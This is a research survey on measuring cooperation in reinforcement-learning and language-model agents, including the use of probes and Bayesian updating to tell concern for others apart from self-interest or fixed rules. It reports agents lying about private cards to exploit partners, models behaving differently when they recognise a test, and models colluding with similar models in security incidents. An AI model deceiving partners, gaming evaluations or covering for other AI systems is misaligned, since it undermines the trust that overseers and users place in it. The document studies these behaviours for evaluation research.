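Training can also make a cooperative model less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of language models against copies of themselves, rewarding each player for its own points. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they removed the game's name and called the moves A and B so that the models could not rely on what they had read about it. All the models at first earned more than greedy players would, but they played more greedily as training continued.

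In another of their games, two players divide ten coins that are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player holds a private card showing rock, paper or scissors, and the winning card determines who values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then claim coins. After training, the players described their cards honestly and then claimed all the coins for themselves. They had the information they needed to divide the coins well, but no incentive to do so.

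When Piche and colleagues rewarded players for the sum of both scores, pairs of them reached the highest possible total in this game. Paired with greedy players, however, they were easy to exploit, like the prosocial agents in the first Melting Pot tests. Piche and colleagues therefore tried a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out for a player than expected. Leaving out the discounting, the method strengthens or weakens an action in proportion to

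A₁ + β × (sum of the agent's own past advantages) × A₂,

where A₁ is the action's advantage for the agent, A₂ is its advantage for the co-player, and β sets the weight of the second term. Suppose that β is 1 and that an action costs the agent 1 point and gives its co-player 2. If the agent's past advantages add up to +1, the result is −1 + 2 = 1, and training encourages the action. If they add up to −1, the result is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The agent learns to help a co-player when things have been going well for it and to hurt the co-player when they have not.

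This produced tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar behaviour in the coin game. When Piche and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to cooperate. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a commercial model, a new agent instead began to profit at its opponent's expense after about 150 training steps, sometimes by lying about its card. The reciprocating agents therefore succeeded with new partners. But their training values the co-player's reward positively or negatively depending on how well the agent itself is doing, so they are better described as cooperating instrumentally than as being concerned for others. Piche and colleagues trained agents on each game separately, so the results do not show whether reciprocity learned in one game carries over to another.

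Newer models may also be less cooperative to begin with. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues report in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Lu and colleagues similarly found that two small OpenAI reasoning models hardly ever cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These models were presumably trained on as much text about fairness as GPT-4o, so having the concept of fairness does not ensure that a model acts on it.

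### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar worlds

The 2024 Concordia contest tested language models without fine-tuning. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams built agents around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams could write only the *scaffold*, the surrounding code that gives the model a memory, does calculations and prepares its prompts. The agents haggled in a fruit market, organised strikes, chose pubs with friends, formed alliances between villages and competed in a reality show. As in Melting Pot, they met unfamiliar co-players, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as visitors.

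The average score on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' simple "rational" baseline agent. Scores varied widely between scenarios, and one scenario's average was close to 0.9. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

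Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to those scenarios. Since nobody changed the model's weights, any overfitting must have been in the scaffolds, so the instructions around a model can also contain a rule that works only in particular environments. The low average is weaker evidence about language models in general, because Gemma 2 was small even in 2024 and sometimes lost track of its task or produced irrelevant text. The organisers also designed most scenarios to reward agents for finding mutual gains, which a capable selfish agent would look for too.

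*Alignment Propagation*, by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, provides the clearest example of transfer between different environments. They used a leading model to generate examples of cooperative play in the Red-Black Game, a dilemma in which players discuss their choices as a group, and fine-tuned another model on them. Adding one fine-tuned agent to a group of untrained ones raised cooperation in new Red-Black scenarios from 26% to 62%, and adding five raised it to 96%. They then placed the fine-tuned agents, without further training, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs. The fine-tuned agents succeeded in 91.5% of trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents.

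The agents had to negotiate in a world with different rules, so a preference for one action's name could not explain this result, but a general habit of agreeable conversation might. An agent that accepts almost any offer will complete many trades, including ones that benefit both sides. One could distinguish this habit from learned cooperation by offering the agents trades that would harm the other side and seeing whether they still accept.

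### A general concept or a familiar wording?

A hopeful reading of this evidence is that pretraining has already taught the model a general concept of cooperation, and fine-tuning only needs to make the model act on it. A sceptical reading is that the model has learned to choose whatever its prompt makes sound cooperative. It would then be relying on wording as the agents in CoinRun and the orchard relied on geometry, for example when the orchard agent learned to stay on the left.

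The transfer to Sugarscape and the drop in harmful actions reported in *Pedagogical Games* are better evidence for the hopeful reading than anything from the agents trained in simulated worlds. They count against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the model learned a fixed preference for one label. But a general habit of sounding cooperative could transfer just as widely as concern for others, because both can draw on everything the model has read. For example, the utilitarian model cooperated where joint defection was better, so its cooperative behaviour transferred further than the goal behind it.

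Context affects what models choose. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in stories where the most profitable choice meant, for example, breaking a contract. Models did not consistently choose the ethical action, and their choices depended strongly on the type of game and on whether their survival was at stake. Such sensitivity is a fault when only the wording changes, but not necessarily when the story adds a morally relevant fact, such as a broken contract, that a person might also respond to.

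*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two prompts that nearly isolate the effect of wording. Both describe the same ten-round game with the same payoffs, but one calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. Even the plainer prompt names the Prisoner's Dilemma and uses its loaded vocabulary. Both prompts tell the model to maximize its own points, so a model that gave up points for its partner's sake would be disobeying its instructions.

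In a better probe environment, the wording and the outcome would conflict. Suppose one move takes a point from the model and gives its partner three, while the other changes nothing. The instructions describe the payoffs but do not give the model a goal. The experimenter then varies the first move's name and, in the last case, its effect on the partner.

| The costly move | Model with concern for others | Model that follows cooperative wording |
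|---|---|---|
| Called "help"; partner gains 3 | Chooses it | Chooses it |
| Called "B"; partner gains 3 | Chooses it | No clear prediction |
| Called "exploit"; partner gains 3 | Chooses it | Avoids it |
| Called "help"; partner loses 3 | Avoids it | Chooses it |

A selfish model would avoid the costly move in every row. A model that misread the payoffs might appear to follow the wording, so the experimenter should also ask it what each move would do to the partner. The contradictory labels might also make a model suspect it was being tested, which could change its behaviour. More natural stories would reduce that risk, for example one in which a friendly-sounding favour leaves a neighbour worse off.

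## What a cooperation score from one environment can show

Suppose an evaluator watches the orchard agent through many ordinary episodes, with fruit in both patches, and gives it a high cooperation score. The evaluator can use *Bayes' rule* to work out how much the score should change their opinion of the agent's motives. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by how likely the score would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the products so they add up to one. The numbers below are invented.

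### A worked update

Before testing, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.2 to concern for others, 0.3 to self-interest and 0.5 to an environment-bound rule. Agents of all three kinds do well in the training orchard, so a high score is 95% likely under each. Multiplying each probability by 0.95 gives 0.19, 0.285 and 0.475, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 again, so a high score leaves the evaluator's probabilities unchanged.

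A high score counts against any explanation that predicted a low one. If the evaluator had also thought there was a 20% chance that the agent was incompetent, and an incompetent agent had a 5% chance of scoring well, a high score would lower the probability of incompetence to about 1%.

The bare-patch probe is more informative about motives because the explanations imply different results. Suppose a concerned agent cedes fruit 80% of the time, and self-interested and rule-following agents each do so 10% of the time.

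| Result | Concern | Self-interest | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the probe | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Cedes fruit | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Keeps all the fruit | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Keeps all the fruit, but may not have perceived the need | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The last row assumes a 50% chance that the agent could not perceive its neighbour's need. If it could not, a concerned agent would cede fruit only 10% of the time. Overall, a concerned agent would then keep everything with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so keeping everything is weaker evidence against concern. If a capability check shows that the agent did perceive the need, the probability of concern drops to 0.05. If the check shows that it could not, the probability returns to 0.2, because the refusal was then equally likely under all three explanations.

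Adding the probe with the absent co-player helps distinguish the rule from the other two explanations. Suppose that the agent has ceded fruit and now crosses to the richer patch when alone, which is 90% likely under either concern or self-interest and 10% likely under the rule. The probability of the rule falls to 0.03, and that of concern rises to 0.82. Concern is still just over five times as likely as self-interest, as it was before the probe, because crossing is equally likely under both.

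People will disagree about the starting probabilities. A sceptic who began with 0.02 for concern would reach only 0.14 after seeing the agent cede fruit. An evaluator can still usefully tell both readers that the result was eight times as likely under concern as under either rival.

### Ten orchards that may count as one

Multiplying the evidence from probes in ten orchards would be valid only if the results were independent. Ten successes would then favour concern by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

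But the 10% of rule-following agents that cede fruit may have learned the rule "leave fruit when you see bare trees" rather than ceding it by luck. Such an agent will cede fruit in every orchard with bare trees. If the other agents are equally consistent, ten successes are no stronger evidence of concern than one, and the probability of concern stays at 0.67. Testing the agent in a single orchard where the neighbour's trees are full but the neighbour goes hungry because of a broken ladder could provide more evidence. If ceding fruit there is again eight times as likely under concern as under the remaining alternative, a success raises the probability of concern to 0.94.

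Most sets of tests are neither fully independent nor exact repeats. When the results of n tests have an average correlation of ρ, they measure an agent's average behaviour about as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests would. Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 are about as precise as 1.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are about as precise as 1.1. Repeating tests in one kind of orchard still helps to establish how reliably an agent does something there, but not why it does it.

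CoinRun is an extreme case. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they set aside nearly 100 million generated levels for training. The levels varied in many ways but not in the coin's position, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Testing it on another thousand such levels would not have shown which goal it had learned. Making the coin invisible in levels where it had moved was far more informative. The agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, so it had evidently been hitting the coin by accident.

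Varying the right feature in training also helped much more than adding levels. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance how much a feature needs to vary. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. These mice still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

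An evaluator should therefore identify what each explanation depends on before choosing environments. If both patches are always healthy, concern, self-interest and "stay left" all predict the same behaviour, even if the test set includes new tree layouts, colours and map sizes.

### Varying what a language model has to gain

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) apply this reasoning to language models. They tell a model in its prompt that it is one of many running on a platform, that it must pay 10 credits per round for upkeep, and that it will be shut down if its balance falls below zero. The model then chooses between packages of work for itself and another model. In one example, it has 9 credits. One package pays it 1 credit, just enough to keep it running, and pays the other model nothing. The alternative pays it nothing and the other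 model 100 credits, so choosing that package means accepting shutdown.

A model that makes this sacrifice might value the other model's success, or it might expect the other model to pursue goals that they share. Perrault and Wilder describe four ways of narrowing down the explanation:

- Change only what the model could gain by cooperating, for example by making its decisions public. If it gives more, reputation is probably part of the reason.
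- Offer something that is pleasant to have but hard to use for anything else. They use tasks that models prefer doing. Giving up a preferred task so that another model can have one, in a single encounter, is better evidence of concern than giving up credits.
- Change the partner in a way that makes no difference to its usefulness. If the model treats it differently, usefulness cannot be the whole explanation. If it does not, the evaluator has learned nothing, because the model may value both partners equally.
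- Change the partner in a way that does affect its usefulness. If the model treats it the same, usefulness probably matters little. A change in treatment would be ambiguous, because the model may care more about one partner than the other as well as finding it more useful.

Each conclusion depends on an assumption about what the change affects, so the paper recommends combining several kinds of change and tests this approach on three recent models. Claude Fable 5.1 weighted credits for nearly every partner as heavily as its own, and making its decisions public had little effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more when future partners could see their decisions. An evaluator who tested Sol only in public would have overestimated how much it gives in private.

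Perrault and Wilder found that Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to a partner described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork", though the descriptions were otherwise identical. They infer that Sol has other-regarding preferences that depend on how close the partner seems. But if Sol regards its continuation as itself, it may only be acting in its own interest. Because changing one word had such a large effect, Sol's choices also look more like sensitivity to wording than concern for the partner's outcome.

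The models' stated reasons could not have replaced these comparisons. The summaries of Sol's reasoning barely mentioned several of its changes in behaviour. GLM's full reasoning was available and explained more of its behaviour, though not all of it.

The same questions arise outside the laboratory. Perrault and Wilder mention security incidents in which OpenAI's models cooperated with similar models, apparently giving up some of their own chances of success to help the group. If a copy's reward conflicted with theirs, the models should still help it if they valued the group for its own sake, but should stop if they helped only because copies share their goals. No one would want to encourage the cooperation in these incidents, and the incidents alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

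### The case against toy dilemmas

Researchers still often test language models on classic games. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues against relying on such games. Tilli is an associate director of the foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

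She objects that these games are too simple to support predictions about complicated situations. In more realistic scenarios, however, an agent may do badly because it reasons poorly rather than because it is unwilling to cooperate. Language models also react to how a game is framed, even when its strategic structure stays the same, and their training data probably included descriptions of the famous games.

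Models can also cooperate because they are strategically incompetent. A model that doesn't notice how it could profit by defecting will cooperate, and this may reassure an evaluator for the wrong reason, as the peaceful agents in Gathering might have done. A more capable model could stop cooperating. Tilli describes current language-model agents as not very strategic. This is probably less true of the newest ones, since Sol and GLM responded sensibly when they had a reputation to protect, but they still seemed to miss some opportunities. In one condition, Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation, that it would run many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits. Models that expect copies of themselves to choose as they do could gain by favouring those copies, but only Fable behaved as if it had worked this out.

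Her last objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose the agent in the orchard example has an even chance of recognising the test, and always cedes fruit to make a good impression if it does. A concerned agent then cedes with probability 0.9 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.55. Seeing the agent cede raises the probability that it is concerned from 0.2 to only 0.29, compared with 0.67 in the earlier calculation. A refusal still lowers it to 0.05, because an agent that recognised the test would not have refused.

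Nobody knows how often models recognise tests, but the share of responses that mention one gives a minimum. Perrault and Wilder examined 400 responses from each model across all conditions. In the ordinary condition, GLM referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its responses and Fable in 4%. When the prompt told them they were in an evaluation, the figures rose only to 46% and 29%. Sol mentioned a test or simulation in 4 of its 400 responses. A model can evidently know it is being tested without mentioning it, so silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

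Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Sol and GLM became less generous when told they were being evaluated. They may have been responding to the stated measure of success, the credits they earned, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recognising a test. It does suggest that models may try to provide whatever evaluators seem to want, whether that is generosity or a high score.

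### Measuring separate properties

Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into properties that researchers can measure separately. Her list, from a 2025 workshop, has 27 properties in five groups: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, behaviour towards norms, and strategic skill. The properties include altruism, spite, patience, keeping commitments, and being easy to exploit. Researchers would measure the degree to which an agent has each property, and separately study how that property affects what happens when agents interact.

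Measuring an agent's properties separately can show more than a single cooperation score. Two agents might both score 80%, one because it is generous but easily exploited and the other because it is selfish but understands that cheating would provoke retaliation. Separate measurements would reveal this difference and help to predict which agent will stop cooperating when retaliation becomes impossible. Researchers can also test one property in many tasks, some of which may be harder for the agent to recognise as tests.

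Smith and colleagues inferred from scores in the Concordia contest that the best agents differed from a simple baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. A high cooperation score in that contest may therefore have largely measured persuasion.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the necessary materials. It contains questions for 28 *propensities*, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. It separates altruism (valuing others' gains) from cooperativeness (preferring joint outcomes). Each propensity has questions set in ten contexts, such as financial advice and cybersecurity.

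Ten contexts may not be ten independent tests, however. One language model wrote all the questions from two fixed prompts, and every question has one option that expresses the propensity being measured, one that expresses it less, and one that is wrong for another reason. A model that learned to spot the generous-sounding option could choose it in every context. Romero and colleagues have so far checked only the questions and have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's altruism. In that check, a second model, which did not see the intended range of propensity levels for each question, reproduced both ends of the range exactly for 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

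An evaluator who measures altruism separately still needs test cases in which concern for others and following a rule would lead to different behavior. These may be easier to design for one property than for cooperation as a whole.

Tilli has another doubt about her own proposal. If researchers have overlooked or misdefined an important property, their earlier analysis might become obsolete. She therefore wants to keep simulated dilemmas as a check. Researchers would use agents' measured properties to predict how a group will behave, then run the simulation. A wrong prediction would suggest that the list of properties is missing something. Using a toy dilemma this way is better than judging the agents by its outcome.

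The missing property may not belong to any single agent. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, adds "interactive properties" that appear only in relation to other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, a call for research proposals, also covers groups whose collective goals or abilities nobody could predict by studying each member alone. It lists research on the link between individual properties and group outcomes as still needing funding.

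### When a narrow score is enough

This may not matter to someone who only wants to run the original orchard. If both patches stay healthy and the same two agents work in them, "stay left" is a good enough way to avoid conflict.

A score from one environment can support a strong prediction about similar episodes. If an agent completes 1,000 ordinary episodes without a conflict, and future episodes resemble those, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the conflict rate is below about 0.3%. This calculation requires no assumption about the agent's motives. But if 1% of future episodes are of an unfamiliar kind and the agent fails in all of them, the overall failure rate could reach about 1.3%. That rate may be acceptable if a failure means some lost fruit, but not if it means that a neighbour starves.

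A fixed rule can even be preferable to concern for other agents. A warehouse manager may want each robot to keep to its lane even if it decides that another robot needs help. The rule is easier to predict and check. Agents that care about each other could also cooperate in ways their owners would object to, as the security incidents suggest.

Perrault and Wilder accept that results from their simplified world may not predict how language models behave elsewhere, but they warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as "not real" because the model was responding to cues about what people expected. Models respond to such cues all the time, including when their actions have real effects. If the same cues will be present in deployment, behaviour that depends on them may be what the evaluator needs to measure.

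This defence is weak because it assumes that deployment will continue to resemble the test. Co-players may learn to exploit a predictable agent, and agents can change their own surroundings, as the tree-chopping agent did when its skill improved. Anyone relying on a narrow score therefore needs to monitor the conditions the rule depends on, such as the health of both patches, and have a plan for when those conditions change.

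### What an evaluation report should state

A score is much easier to interpret if the evaluator reports how the agent was trained, what changed in the tests, whether the agent was able to do what the tests required, and which explanations of the score remain possible. The table gives an invented example for an orchard agent.

| Item | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Training reward | Own apples plus 0.8 times the co-player's apples |
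| What the tests varied | Co-player's patch healthy or bare; co-player present or absent |
| What stayed the same | Map, co-player's policy, cause of the shortage |
| Capability checks | The agent can see the other patch and can carry fruit there |
| Results | Ceded fruit in 17 of 20 episodes with a bare patch; crossed in 19 of 20 when alone |
| Explanations left standing | Concern for others; a rule to leave fruit when trees are bare; self-interest, if the co-player could repay the agent |

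Readers need to know the training reward to diagnose goal misgeneralization. Developers of commercial language models may not disclose it, in which case an evaluator should say that it is unknown. For language models, the evaluator should also state how often the model mentioned being tested, and make clear that the model may have recognized the test more often without saying so.

Listing what stayed the same keeps readers from mistaking 20 similar episodes for 20 independent pieces of evidence. Listing the remaining explanations also keeps them from taking "cooperative" to mean "concerned for others", an inference that Mao and colleagues were careful not to make about their own agents.

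The evaluator can also use the remaining explanations to choose what to test next. In this example, the evaluator could leave the neighbour's trees full, break its ladder, and make sure it cannot repay the agent.
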